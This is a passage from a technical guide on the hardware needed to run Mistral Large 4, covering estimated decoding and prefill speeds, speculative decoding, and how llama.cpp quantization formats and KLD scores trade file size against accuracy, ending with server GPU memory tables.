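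Official recommendations don't always follow from the formulas. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* recommends one B200 for the NVFP4 version of Small 4, or two for the full context of 256K tokens. Small 4 also uses MLA, and the serving command in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* selects software for it. By the MLA formula, a full context takes only 6 GB, so one B200 should have room for the weights and more than a dozen full-length conversations. The second GPU may be meant for serving many users at once, since vLLM's command allows up to 128 simultaneous conversations, or the recommendation may just include a safety margin.

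A model that fits in memory may still not run. The forum post on Small 4 describes a 66 GB file on a DGX Spark with 128 GB of memory. The weights took up only about half of that memory, but the stable version of SGLang still failed, and the poster had to use a different build.

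## How fast it can run, by calculation

Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth and prefill speed on arithmetic, so Mistral Large 4 has two separate speed limits.

### The bandwidth ceiling

With a single user, the program reads every active weight once for each token it writes, which sets a ceiling:

most tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

Unsloth's 378 GB file averages 2.88 bits per weight. At that average, the 52 billion active weights take up

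52 × 10⁹ × 2.88 / 8 ≈ 18.7 GB.

Apple's M3 Ultra, a chip for the Mac Studio, can read 819 GB of memory per second and do 26 trillion operations per second, according to EXO Labs figures that the programmer Willison cites on his blog. Reading the 18.7 GB needed for each token takes it 23 milliseconds, which limits it to about 44 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token, about 104 billion operations, takes only 4 milliseconds.

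In practice the ceiling is lower, because the weights that every token uses are probably stored at more than the 2.88-bit average. They make up only 2% of the model, so keeping them at higher precision adds little to the file size. Mistral does this in its own 4-bit checkpoint, which uses NVFP4 for the experts and FP8 for the other layers, according to Digital Matters. But the weights that every token uses are almost 40% of what the machine reads for each token, so their precision has a large effect on speed.

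Suppose the 378 GB file stores the 20 billion always-used weights at 6 bits. They take 15 GB, which leaves 363 GB for the routed experts, or 2.82 bits per weight. The machine then reads

- 20 × 10⁹ × 6 / 8 = 15 GB of always-used weights, and
- 32 × 10⁹ × 2.82 / 8 ≈ 11.3 GB of routed experts,

for a total of about 26 GB per token. The M3 Ultra's ceiling drops to 31 tokens per second. At 8 bits instead of 6, it would be 26.

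This also means a smaller file speeds up the model less than its size suggests. Unsloth's 605 GB file is 2.6 times as large as its smallest, which is 233 GB. If both keep the always-used weights at 6 bits, the machine reads about 33 GB per token from the large file and 22 GB from the small one, a ratio of only 1.5.

### Ceilings by machine

The table gives ceilings for the 378 GB file. For a machine that isn't listed, divide its bandwidth in GB/s by 26.

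| Machine | Bandwidth | Every weight at 2.88 bits | Always-used weights at 6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M3 Ultra | 819 GB/s | 44 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s |
| Server CPU, 12 channels of DDR5-6400 | 614 GB/s | 33 tokens/s | 23 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 15 tokens/s | 10 tokens/s |
| SSD on four PCIe 5.0 lanes | 16 GB/s | 0.9 tokens/s | 0.6 tokens/s |

The CPU and SSD figures are the theoretical limits of the connections. All four ceilings leave out the KV cache and the time the program loses between steps, so measured speeds will be lower.

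These speeds look fine for chat, but reasoning makes the wait much longer. If the model writes 5,000 reasoning tokens before it answers, they would take at least 2 minutes 40 seconds on the M3 Ultra, at least 8 minutes on the Spark, and more than two hours from the SSD.

The Spark's row is also somewhat hypothetical, because one Spark has 128 GB of memory and can't hold the file, though four could. If each of the four stores a quarter of the layers, they work one after another and the ceiling stays at 10 tokens per second. With tensor parallelism, each stores a quarter of every matrix and all four read at once, which raises the ceiling to about 42, but they must also exchange results over the network in every layer, which reduces some of the speedup.

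Leaving even a small share of the model on disk slows generation considerably. Suppose a Mac with an M3 Ultra is a little short of memory and leaves 10% of the routed experts on the SSD. With even routing, each token needs about 1.1 GB from the disk, which takes 70 milliseconds to read, on top of 31 milliseconds for everything else. This lowers the ceiling from 31 tokens per second to 10. A program can reduce the slowdown by keeping the most frequently used experts in memory, but a slightly smaller file that fits completely in memory is almost certainly the better choice.

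### One GPU and a lot of RAM

In the common home setup, with the always-used weights on a graphics card and the routed experts in ordinary RAM, the GPU reads 15 GB per token and the CPU reads 11.3 GB. Within a layer, the attention step has to finish before the routed experts can start, so the two times add up:

time per token = 15 / GPU bandwidth + 11.3 / RAM bandwidth.

NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. Together with the 12-channel server CPU from the table, it gives

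15 / 1,792 + 11.3 / 614 = 0.0084 + 0.0184 = 0.0268 seconds,

or about 37 tokens per second. The CPU alone could reach only 23. A faster card would help less and less, because even an infinitely fast one couldn't get past 54 tokens per second with this RAM. The 5090 would also have about 17 GB left over for the cache and buffers.

On a desktop PC with two memory channels (102 GB/s), RAM bandwidth is the main limit on speed. The 378 GB file doesn't fit in 256 GB of RAM, but the 233 GB file does, with part of it on the GPU. Generating each token then requires reading about 6.8 GB from RAM, which allows at most 13 tokens per second. The GPU accounts for about a ninth of the time per token.

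### Why a long prompt takes minutes

In prefill, the program reads each weight only once per batch of tokens. A batch of 2,048 tokens uses almost every expert, so the program has to read the whole 378 GB file, which takes an M3 Ultra about half a second. The arithmetic for that batch takes around ten seconds, so more memory bandwidth would hardly speed up prefill.

At two operations per active weight for each token, a prompt of 100,000 tokens needs

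2 × 52 × 10⁹ × 100,000 ≈ 10¹⁶ operations.

At a sustained 20 trillion operations per second, a plausible rate for a chip with the M3 Ultra's peak of 26 trillion, this takes 520 seconds, or nearly nine minutes. Using 49 billion instead of 52 would be slightly more accurate, since the program needs the output layer only for the last token of the prompt, and would lower the estimate by half a minute. A 1,000-token question takes about five seconds.

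For a coding agent, the nine minutes apply only to text the model hasn't processed yet. If the program keeps the KV cache between turns, a new 5,000-token file takes 26 seconds, plus extra time for attention that grows with the amount of text before it. If the program loses part of the cache, it has to process that text again. For example, when the agent changes something near the start of the prompt, the program has to reprocess everything after the change.

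EXO puts the Spark at 100 trillion operations per second, almost four times the rate of the Mac's M3 Ultra chip, but with a third of the bandwidth. When Tom's Hardware ran a much smaller mixture-of-experts model, a Mac Studio with an M4 Max chip generated text faster than the Spark's GB10 chip, but the GB10 processed prompts faster. Newer Apple chips are catching up in arithmetic speed. Apple reports that the M5 produces the first token up to four times as fast as the M4.

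EXO combined the two machines by running prefill on a Spark and sending the KV cache over 10-gigabit Ethernet to a Mac for decoding. That connection carries at most 1.25 GB/s. At the cache size estimated earlier for Large 4, sending 100,000 tokens would take about 7 seconds, far less than the several minutes saved on prefill. But both sides need all the weights, so the 378 GB file would require about four Sparks as well as a Mac with 512 GB of memory.

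On a machine with one GPU and a lot of RAM, llama.cpp can copy the experts from RAM to the GPU for large batches, because the CPU is slow at arithmetic. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries about 64 GB/s, so copying 363 GB of experts takes nearly 6 seconds for each batch. With batches of 2,048 tokens, a 100,000-token prompt needs 49 batches and about four and a half minutes of copying. Batches of 8,192 tokens would cut that to a little over a minute, but would need larger buffers on the GPU.

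### The cost of attention

The 10¹⁶ operations cover only the multiplications by the weights. Ordinary attention also compares every pair of tokens, and a prompt of n tokens has about n²/2 pairs, or 5 billion for 100,000 tokens.

This estimate again borrows from Large 3, with 128 heads, and assumes keys of 192 numbers and values of 128. In 72 layers, each pair costs

2 × (192 + 128) × 128 × 72 ≈ 5.9 million operations.

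For 5 billion pairs that makes 3 × 10¹⁶, three times as much as the weights. Prefill would take 33 minutes instead of nine.

Large 4's sparse attention avoids most of this. The main attention step selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens, so it needs only about 1 to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, depending on how the program arranges the MLA arithmetic. The indexer still has to score every earlier token. In DeepSeek's design, it has 64 small heads of 128 numbers each, and the scoring would add about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations if all 72 layers ran an indexer. Some of Large 4's layers reuse another layer's selection, so the actual figure is lower. At 20 trillion operations per second, the whole prompt takes about 11 minutes if only a quarter of the layers run their own indexer, and about 17 minutes in the worst case.

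The indexer's work still grows with the square of the length, so it takes the largest share of the processing time for very long texts. At this speed, a full context of 1,048,576 tokens needs an hour and a half for the weights alone, and the indexer would add between two and nine hours. A context that long will therefore rarely be practical on a home machine, even one with enough memory to hold it.

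Long texts slow down decode too, because the program reads from the cache for every new token. At 128,000 tokens, it reads about 1.4 GB of selected entries and indexer keys each time, which lowers the M3 Ultra's ceiling only from 31 to 30 tokens per second. A program that ran the model without the sparse selection would read the whole 10.6 GB cache each time, which would lower the ceiling to 22 tokens per second.

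### Speculative decoding

Decode leaves the processor mostly idle, so a program can use the spare arithmetic to check several guesses at once. In speculative decoding, a small draft network proposes the next few tokens and the large model processes them all in one pass, like a very short prompt. The program keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one the large model rejects, and adds one token that the large model produces in the same pass. According to vLLM (2026), this preserves the large model's output behaviour, so a bad draft wastes time but doesn't reduce the quality of the output.

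If the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 0.7, three drafted tokens yield on average

1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ ≈ 2.5 tokens per pass.

A dense model reads the same weights for four tokens as for one, so it would write about 2.5 times as fast, before counting the time spent drafting.

In a mixture of experts, the router chooses experts separately for each of the four tokens in that pass. If the choices were random, the four tokens together would need 128 × (1 − (124/128)⁴) ≈ 15 different experts in each layer, instead of the 4 needed for one token. The table shows this calculation for the 378 GB file, with the always-used weights at 6 bits and ignoring drafting time.

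| Drafted tokens | Tokens per pass | Experts read per layer | Read per pass | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 26 GB | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 37 GB | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 48 GB | 1.20 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 58 GB | 1.15 |

Drafting one or two tokens at a time gives roughly the largest speed-up, which is at most 20%. If the large model accepted only half the drafted tokens, drafting three at a time would be slower than not drafting at all. Real routing isn't random, and neighbouring tokens probably share more experts than they would under random routing, so the true speed-up should be between these figures and those for a dense model.

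Drafting helps less with a GPU and RAM, because the extra experts all come from the slower memory. On the server CPU with the RTX 5090, drafting one token raises speed by 2%, while drafting three lowers it by 14%. Faster drafting doesn't solve this. *P-EAGLE* (2026) describes a draft network that proposes its tokens in parallel instead of one by one, which made it 1.10 to 1.36 times as fast as the older EAGLE-3 method on three models. But the large model still has to read the experts for every token it checks.

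Speculative decoding helps more on servers with many users, because their batches already use most of the experts. For the 428-billion-parameter MiniMax M3, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · Speculative Decoding* reports 88% more tokens per GPU at the same speed for each user.

### Is there a draft network for Large 4?

Mistral has made draft heads for other models. A draft head is a small add-on network that works from the large model's own hidden states. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B Eagle* is one, and its example command drafts three tokens at a time. vLLM's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* mentions another, and vLLM includes code for a Large 3 draft head.

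It is unclear whether Large 4 has a draft head. Digital Matters doesn't list one among the published versions, and the vLLM command that CodeReport Global copies from Hugging Face's guide has no option for speculative decoding. This is weak evidence, since a basic command would leave that option out anyway, and Mistral could still release a draft head later.

Some models have the draft network built in, as a multi-token prediction head. Unsloth says Qwen4's files include one, which llama.cpp loads only with the setting `--spec-type draft-mtp`. This setting would help Large 4 only if its GGUF files contained such a head.

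The program can also draft without an extra network, by finding where the last few tokens appeared earlier in the text and proposing whatever followed them there. This works well when the model is rewriting a file it has just read, since most of the lines stay the same, but hardly ever in ordinary conversation. For someone running Large 4 at home, it is probably the only kind of drafting worth trying for now.

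## How the weights are compressed and what tests show is lost

Unsloth's smallest file for Mistral Large 4 is less than a quarter the size of Mistral's FP8 checkpoint, though it still contains every expert. Nearly all of the reduction comes from rounding the weights to a few permitted values. How much is lost depends on how the quantizer (the program that makes the file) sets those values and which layers it rounds most heavily.

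### Rounding one block of weights

Q4_0, one of the simplest 4-bit formats in llama.cpp, divides the weights into blocks of 32. For each block, the file stores one scale and 32 whole numbers from −8 to 7. The program recovers each weight by multiplying the corresponding whole number by the block's scale.

The table shows this for a block of eight made-up weights. The largest in magnitude is −0.080, so the quantizer sets the scale to 0.080 / 8 = 0.010, divides every weight by that scale and rounds the result. The last three columns repeat this with 2 bits, which allow only the whole numbers −2 to 1, so the scale is 0.040.

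| Weight | 4-bit number | Weight after rounding | Error | 2-bit number | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 3 | 0.030 | −0.001 | 1 | 0.040 | +0.009 |
| −0.012 | −1 | −0.010 | +0.002 | 0 | 0 | +0.012 |
| 0.007 | 1 | 0.010 | +0.003 | 0 | 0 | −0.007 |
| −0.080 | −8 | −0.080 | 0 | −2 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 0.044 | 4 | 0.040 | −0.004 | 1 | 0.040 | −0.004 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |
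| −0.026 | −3 | −0.030 | −0.004 | −1 | −0.040 | −0.014 |
| 0.018 | 2 | 0.020 | +0.002 | 0 | 0 | −0.018 |

The average error, ignoring signs, is about 0.002 at 4 bits and 0.008 at 2 bits. Some of the errors cancel when the program multiplies the weights by the inputs and adds up the results. If all eight inputs are 1, the original weights give a sum of −0.016, the 4-bit weights −0.020 and the 2-bit weights −0.040.

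One large weight can make the rounding coarser for its whole block. If the −0.080 were −0.320, the 4-bit scale would rise to 0.040, and the other seven weights would be rounded exactly as coarsely as in the 2-bit columns. Smaller blocks limit this loss of precision but need more scales.

### K formats and IQ formats

The K formats in llama.cpp save space by compressing the scales too. Q4_K puts 256 weights in a superblock, made up of eight blocks of 32. Each block has a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset, which shifts the permitted values up or down. Two 16-bit numbers for the whole superblock set the range of these small scales and offsets. The total is

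256 × 4 + 8 × (6 + 6) + 2 × 16 = 1,152 bits,

or 4.5 bits per weight. Q4_0 also takes 4.5 bits, but it has no offset, so it wastes some of its 16 values when the weights in a block lie mostly on one side of zero.

Rounding each weight separately is too crude at very low precision, so the IQ formats for 1 to 3 bits round several weights together. IQ1_S, for example, takes eight weights and makes each one roughly −1, 0 or 1 times the scale. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 such patterns, but the format uses a fixed table of only 2,048, from which the quantizer picks the best fit. A position in that table takes 11 bits, or 1.375 bits per weight. Scales and small shifts bring the total to 1.56 bits per weight.

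Looking up the patterns takes time. In Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks*, the model generated about 85 tokens per second with the IQ formats and about 90 with the others, while prompt processing was no slower. However, 2-bit and 8-bit versions ran at almost the same generation speed, which suggests that only a small part of the model changed format in each test. A file made mostly of IQ formats could slow down more, especially if a CPU does the lookups.

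### Deciding which errors matter

An importance matrix, or imatrix, records which weights have the most influence on the output. To make one, someone runs the original model on sample text and records how large each input to each matrix usually is. An error in a weight matters more if that weight usually meets a large input. The quantizer then looks for the rounding that makes

a₁(w₁ − v₁)² + a₂(w₂ − v₂)² + …

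as small as possible, where w is the original weight, v is the rounded weight and a is the average square of the input.

Suppose the last input in the block above is usually ten times as large as the others, so its a is 100 and theirs is 1. At 2 bits, a scale of 0.040 rounds the last weight, 0.018, to 0. A scale of 0.020 rounds it to 0.020 but changes the large weight from −0.080 to −0.040. Without the importance matrix, the smaller scale gives three times as much error as the larger one. With the matrix, the larger scale gives more than eleven times as much error as the smaller one, so the quantizer chooses the smaller scale.

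Unsloth tags its Large 4 files "imatrix", so it evidently made them this way. The sample text only guides the rounding, and Unsloth doesn't train the model on it.

Calculating an importance matrix for a mixture of experts takes a lot of sample text because each expert processes only a few of the tokens. Unsloth's previous method used more than 1.5 million tokens. Large 4 uses 4 of its 128 experts for each token, so an average expert would process about 47,000 of those tokens, and a rarely used one might process far fewer. The matrix is therefore probably least reliable for experts that handle unusual languages or subjects.

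### More bits for sensitive layers

An importance matrix helps with the rounding inside a layer. Unsloth's "dynamic" method also varies the format from layer to layer, using a different mix of formats for each model.

Unsloth made 121 versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, to find out which parts of a model are sensitive to compression. It varied the number of bits for each type of matrix and measured how far the predictions moved from the original's. Of the three matrices in each expert, the first two were generally fine at 3 bits, and the third was slightly more sensitive. Using 2 bits did more harm. The attention weights were especially sensitive.

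Qwen3.5 combines ordinary attention with another kind of layer that Large 4 doesn't have, so the results may not carry over exactly. If they do, this method suits Large 4 very well. Its attention weights are among the 20 billion parameters that are always used, and storing all of those at 8 bits instead of 3 adds only 12.5 GB, about 3% of the 378 GB file.

The size of the smallest file fits this pattern. If the always-used weights take 6 bits each, the routed experts average about 1.7 bits per weight, just above the 1.56 bits of IQ1_S. So most of the expert weights are probably in IQ1_S, with some in a larger format.

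### The ten files

The bits per weight in this table are calculated from the file sizes, and the other figures come from Unsloth's guide. KLD and top-1 agreement both compare each compressed file's next-token predictions with those of the original model.

| File | Size | Bits per weight | Mean KLD | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_S | 233 GB | 1.78 | 0.1263 | 90.6% |
| UD-IQ1_M | 260 GB | 1.98 | 0.0919 | 92.3% |
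| UD-IQ2_XXS | 302 GB | 2.30 | 0.0566 | 93.9% |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 378 GB | 2.88 | 0.0298 | 95.6% |
| UD-IQ3_XXS | 424 GB | 3.23 | 0.0217 | 96.2% |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 493 GB | 3.76 | 0.0162 | 96.6% |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 605 GB | 4.61 | 0.0071 | 97.8% |
| UD-Q5_K_XL | 784 GB | 5.97 | 0.0038 | 98.5% |
| UD-Q6_K_XL | 890 GB | 6.78 | 0.0032 | 98.6% |
| UD-Q8_K_XL | 1,115 GB | 8.50 | none given | none given |

"UD" stands for Unsloth Dynamic. Every file averages more bits per weight than the number in its name, and the "5-bit" file averages almost 6.

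The guide gives two sizes for the smallest file, 223 GB in the introduction and 233 GB in the table and the hardware advice. One of these may be a typo or the size of an earlier version. Confusion between GB and GiB doesn't explain the gap, since 233 GB is 217 GiB. The larger figure is safer for planning.

Two of the files are well below the "nearly 300 GB" that some press coverage gave for the smallest version. That figure may refer to the smallest file labelled 2-bit, which is 302 GB, or 281 GiB. Someone could easily report 281 GiB as nearly 300 GB.

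The first extra gigabytes help the most. Increasing the file size from 233 to 378 GB cuts the KLD by three-quarters and the rate of disagreement from one token in 11 to one in 23. Adding another 227 GB, to reach the 4-bit file, halves the disagreement rate again. Above 784 GB there is hardly any improvement.

### What KLD and top-1 agreement measure

For these tests, a program typically gives the same text to the original and the quantized model and compares their predictions at every position. Each prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. If P is the original's probability for a token and Q is the quantized model's, then

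KLD = sum of P × ln(P / Q) over all tokens.

The mean KLD is the average KLD over all positions in the text. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models give the highest probability to the same token.

The two measures can disagree, as these made-up predictions show.

| Case | Original | Quantized | KLD | Same top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60%, 30%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.023 | Yes |
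| B | 40%, 39%, 21% | 39%, 40%, 21% | 0.0003 | No |
| C | 98%, 2% | 80%, 20% | 0.153 | Yes |

In case B the models' top tokens differ, but the change is trivial because the original gave its top two tokens nearly equal probability. Many of the differences behind the smallest file's 9.4% figure could be like this, such as a choice between "large" and "big".

Case C counts as agreement but is much more serious, because a program normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities instead of always picking the top one. According to Unsloth, Mistral recommends a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities as they are, and a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95%. With these settings, the original model in case C never picks the second token, while the quantized one picks it one time in five. If that token is a wrong digit or a misspelled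 file name, quantization has introduced an error that top-1 agreement doesn't detect.

KLD is therefore the better of the two measures for normal use. Unsloth also prefers it to perplexity, an older measure of how well a model predicts a given text, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a perplexity score.

The guide doesn't name the reference model. It could be the 8-bit file, which has no scores in the table and would have a KLD of zero from itself, or Mistral's FP8 checkpoint. The choice should hardly matter for the low-bit files, because 8-bit rounding adds very little error compared with low-bit rounding.

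It could matter for the largest files. In Unsloth's Qwen3.5 tests, even the 8-bit file had a mean KLD of 0.0026, close to the 0.0032 of Large 4's 6-bit file. The router is probably one reason. When the fourth and fifth experts have almost the same score, a tiny error can swap them and change the layer's output by much more than the error itself.

Unsloth, the company that made the files, also produced all the scores in the table. It tested the files on seven categories of text, including coding, tool calling and long agent sessions. The sample text it uses to guide the rounding is tuned for chat and agentic coding, so the test text may resemble it. Unsloth has criticised other quantizers for both calibrating and testing on Wikipedia. For Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, it used separate datasets for calibration and testing. If it did the same for Large 4, this problem is small. The files may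 still perform worse than the scores suggest on text very different from the seven categories, such as legal documents in a less common language.

### How small errors add up

In a KLD test, a different prediction at one position doesn't affect the next, because the text is fixed. In real use, the model continues from what it has already written, so one different token can change the rest of the answer.

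If every token had the same independent chance of agreement, the smallest Large 4 file would match the original for 32 tokens in a row about 4% of the time (0.906³² ≈ 0.04). The 378 GB file would do so 24% of the time, and the 605 GB file 49%.

Unsloth compared quantized versions of Qwen3.8-27B with the original. It had each version write 32 tokens, always choosing the most likely one, for each of 300 prompts from coding, command-line, mathematics and other tests. A 1-bit version with 77% top-1 agreement scored only 8%, which apparently means it wrote the same 32 tokens as the original for 8% of the prompts.

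But the simple calculation predicts about 0.02% for that version, which is far too pessimistic. Disagreements cluster where no next token is clearly the most likely, and long stretches of text are easy for both versions to predict. Large 4's compressed files should therefore produce the same text as the original for longer than the percentages above suggest. A different continuation isn't necessarily worse, because two programs can use different variable names and both work.

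Rare but large errors could be a bigger problem, and the mean doesn't show them. Unsloth reports that a 2-bit version of Qwen3.5 had a mean KLD of 0.097 but a 99.9th percentile of 2.9, so one position in a thousand had a KLD above that. If the original model gives a token a probability near 100%, a KLD of 2.9 means the quantized model gives that token about 5%. The 4-bit version's 99.9th percentile was 0.41, which corresponds to about 66%.

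An answer with 5,000 tokens of reasoning has about five positions beyond that percentile. The model may correct a slip later in its reasoning, but an agent that runs a wrong command may not be able to undo it. The table for Large 4 gives only averages, so it doesn't show how bad the worst positions are.

### Scores on real tasks

None of this directly shows how often a compressed model gets things wrong. For Gemma 3 27B, a much smaller dense model from Google, Unsloth published both KLD and scores on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

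| Gemma 3 27B version | KLD | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| IQ1_S | 0.973 | 41.9% |
| IQ2_XXS | 0.521 | 59.2% |
| Q2_K_XL | 0.221 | 68.7% |
| Q3_K_XL | 0.081 | 70.9% |
| Q4_K_XL | 0.024 | 71.5% |
| Original at 16 bits | 0 | 71.5% |

The score hardly changes at low KLD and then falls steeply. Large 4's smallest file has a KLD of 0.126, between Gemma's 2-bit and 3-bit versions. If the same relation held, that file would lose roughly one percentage point on this kind of test, and the 378 GB file almost nothing. This is only a rough estimate, because the models and test texts differ and a multiple-choice answer takes only one token.

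Gemma's Q2_K_XL has more than seven times the KLD of Large 4's at nearly the same number of bits per weight. Rounding usually harms very large models less than small ones, and Unsloth has also improved its method since it tested Gemma.

A compressed model can keep the same benchmark score even though some of its answers have changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a paper Unsloth cites, counts "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If a model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others by luck, its score stays the same despite 20 flips. The paper found that KLD closely tracks the number of flips, so KLD is worth taking seriously even when a benchmark shows no loss.

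Compression hurts a model's performance on agent tasks more than on multiple-choice questions. Based on its tests of Qwen3.8-27B, Unsloth warns against using 1-bit files for agents. The 1-bit models could still answer short factual questions, but they repeated text, returned empty answers and often failed to call tools or called them endlessly.

Unsloth's results are much better for a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture of experts with 552 billion parameters plus a separate lookup table. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists the smallest file at 122.4 GB without the table, which works out to 1.77 bits per weight, about the same as Large 4's smallest. Unsloth reports that this version solved 65.8% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and 69.5% in Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the model works on a command line. A model that couldn't call tools would score close to zero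 on both.

These scores show that a 1-bit file of a large model can complete long tasks. They don't show how much performance the compression lost, because that requires the original's scores under the same conditions. The next larger DeepSeek file has 88.2% top-1 agreement, according to Unsloth. Large 4's smallest file has 90.6%, so it is probably usable for agents too, and the warning based on the 27-billion-parameter model is too strict for it.

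However, the DeepSeek file was made with V3.1 of the dynamic method, which seems to be newer than the version used for the Large 4 files. For work where mistakes are serious, the 378 GB file is a much safer choice because it has less than a quarter of the KLD.

Less compressed files have done well on coding tests for some time. In September 2025, Unsloth reported that a 3-bit version of DeepSeek V3.1, another large mixture-of-experts model, scored 75.6% on Aider Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Many uncompressed models scored lower at the time.

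Compression can also make a model wordier. Unsloth claims that its newest files use half as many tokens as other files of the same size. If that is right, a poorly compressed model can take twice as long to answer, even when the answer is correct and it writes just as many tokens per second. On a home machine, that could easily cancel out the speed gained from a smaller file.

### Can another method do better at the same size?

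Several people publish quantized models on Hugging Face, and each allocates bits differently across the weights. Unsloth compared some of their files for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in early 2026. These are the files closest to 20 GB.

| Maker | Format | Size | Mean KLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesSedai | Q4_K_M | 20.6 GB | 0.0096 |
| noctrex | MXFP4 | 20.6 GB | 0.0248 |
| ubergarm | Q4_0 | 19.8 GB | 0.0142 |
| bartowski | Q4_K_M | 19.8 GB | 0.0182 |
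| Unsloth | Q4_K_XL | 19.2 GB | 0.0137 |

A file from noctrex has 2.6 times the KLD of an AesSedai file of the same size. The AesSedai file also has a lower KLD than Unsloth's, though it is 8% larger. In another pair, AesSedai's file is both smaller and lower in KLD, at 24.5 GB and 0.0058 against 26.6 GB and 0.0065 for Unsloth's. So Unsloth's own figures don't support the idea that its files are always the best for their size.

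At lower precision, Unsloth did better. Its IQ3_XXS file and bartowski's were both about 13 GB, but bartowski's had a 70% higher KLD. In Large 4's table, the increase in KLD from the 302 GB file to the 260 GB file is slightly less than that. Choosing layers carefully can therefore save about 40 GB of memory for a model this size.

KLD isn't always a reliable way to choose between files from different makers. Unsloth cites tests by Benjamin Marie of two compressed versions of MiniMax-M2.5, another mixture of experts. Unsloth's 2-bit file did better than AesSedai's 3-bit file on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and on MMLU Pro, despite being 11 GB smaller and having a worse KLD, 0.36 against 0.24. (The page labels these figures as perplexities, but a perplexity can't be below 1, so the KLD and perplexity labels must be swapped.) Unsloth blames the texts used for calibration and testing. Comparing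 files from one maker, as in the Large 4 table, avoids most of this problem because they normally share the same calibration text and test.

Other methods use formats that ordinary llama.cpp can't read. The fork ik_llama.cpp adds formats meant to reduce loss at the same size. ExLlamaV3 also has its own format, but it is designed for models that fit in GPU memory, so it is unsuitable for running Large 4 on most home setups. Unsloth claims that its V3.1 files beat both ExLlamaV3 and a method called GSQ-RCO on Qwen3.8-27B.

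Quantization-aware training retrains the model with the rounding applied, so that the weights adapt to it. Google did this for Gemma 3. According to Unsloth, the 12-billion-parameter version scored 67.07% on MMLU at 4 bits, against 67.15% for the original. But for the 27-billion-parameter version, an ordinary 4-bit file from Unsloth was smaller than Google's retrained one and scored higher, at 71.5% against 70.6%.

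Retraining a model with a trillion parameters takes a large GPU cluster, so hardly anyone except Mistral is likely to try it with Large 4. Better rounding takes much less computing, since it only requires making new files from the published weights. Unsloth lists just three models for V3.1, and Large 4 isn't one of them, so existing methods may well be able to produce a better file of the same size.

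## Running it on data-centre servers: the documented configurations

A company that serves Mistral Large 4 to its own staff will normally keep all the weights in GPU memory and use one of Mistral's two checkpoints instead of a GGUF file. According to Digital Matters, the FP8 checkpoint takes 1.06 TB and the NVFP4 checkpoint takes 610 GB. No single GPU can hold either, and the documented configurations all use at least eight GPUs.

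Mistral reports no loss of accuracy from NVFP4 on the tests it lists, so the smaller checkpoint is the obvious one to try first on suitable GPUs. As with the GGUF files, though, some answers can change even when the overall score does not.

### Which servers the guides cover

The makers of vLLM and SGLang both publish guides to deploying the model. Digital Matters lists the servers those guides cover.

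| Checkpoint | Server | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 16 NVIDIA H200s in two servers | vLLM |
| FP8 | 8 NVIDIA B300s | vLLM and SGLang |
| FP8 | 8 AMD MI350Xs | vLLM |
| NVFP4 | 8 NVIDIA B200s | vLLM |

Hugging Face's welcome post by merve and colleagues adds two examples for vLLM. CodeReport Global reproduces the command for the FP8 checkpoint and describes the NVFP4 example.

| Setting | FP8 command | NVFP4 example |
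|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs |
| Expert parallelism | not set | on |
| Decode-context parallelism | not set | on |
| Longest text | not set | 131,072 tokens |
| Simultaneous sequences | not set | 16 |
| Share of GPU memory vLLM may use | 85% | 85% |

A sequence is one request in progress. A seventeenth request waits until one of the 16 finishes. The length limit covers the prompt, the reasoning and the answer together.

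The FP8 command starts a Docker container, a package that holds vLLM and the software it depends on, from an image made for this model. It also turns on Mistral's parsers, which pick the reasoning and the tool calls out of the model's raw output. A quick chat is a poor test of a new server because, as CodeReport Global warns, a server with the wrong parser can write ordinary text well and still fail when an agent calls a function.

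Mistral's announcement also links to NVIDIA NIM, a range of ready-made containers for running models. For Large 3, NVIDIA's model page lists one server of H200s or B200s for FP8, or one of H100s or A100s for NVFP4. Those recommendations don't apply to Large 4, which is 56% larger.

SGLang has changed since the guides came out. LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026), published on 4 December, introduces clearer rules for compatibility and upgrades but no single big feature. Anyone following an older guide should install the version it names or test v1.0 before relying on it.

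### Which GPUs have enough memory

The table uses the memory sizes that Digital Matters takes from NVIDIA's specifications. The last two columns show how much of the 85% of memory allotted to vLLM remains for the KV cache and working buffers after the weights are loaded.

| GPUs | Total memory | 85% share | Left with FP8 | Left with NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 H200s | 564 GB | 479 GB | doesn't fit | 131 GB short |
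| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 959 GB | 101 GB short | 349 GB |
| 4 B200s | 720 GB | 612 GB | doesn't fit | 2 GB |
| 8 B200s | 1,440 GB | 1,224 GB | 164 GB | 614 GB |
| 4 B300s | 1,050 GB | 893 GB | doesn't fit | 283 GB |
| 8 B300s | 2,100 GB | 1,785 GB | 725 GB | 1,175 GB |

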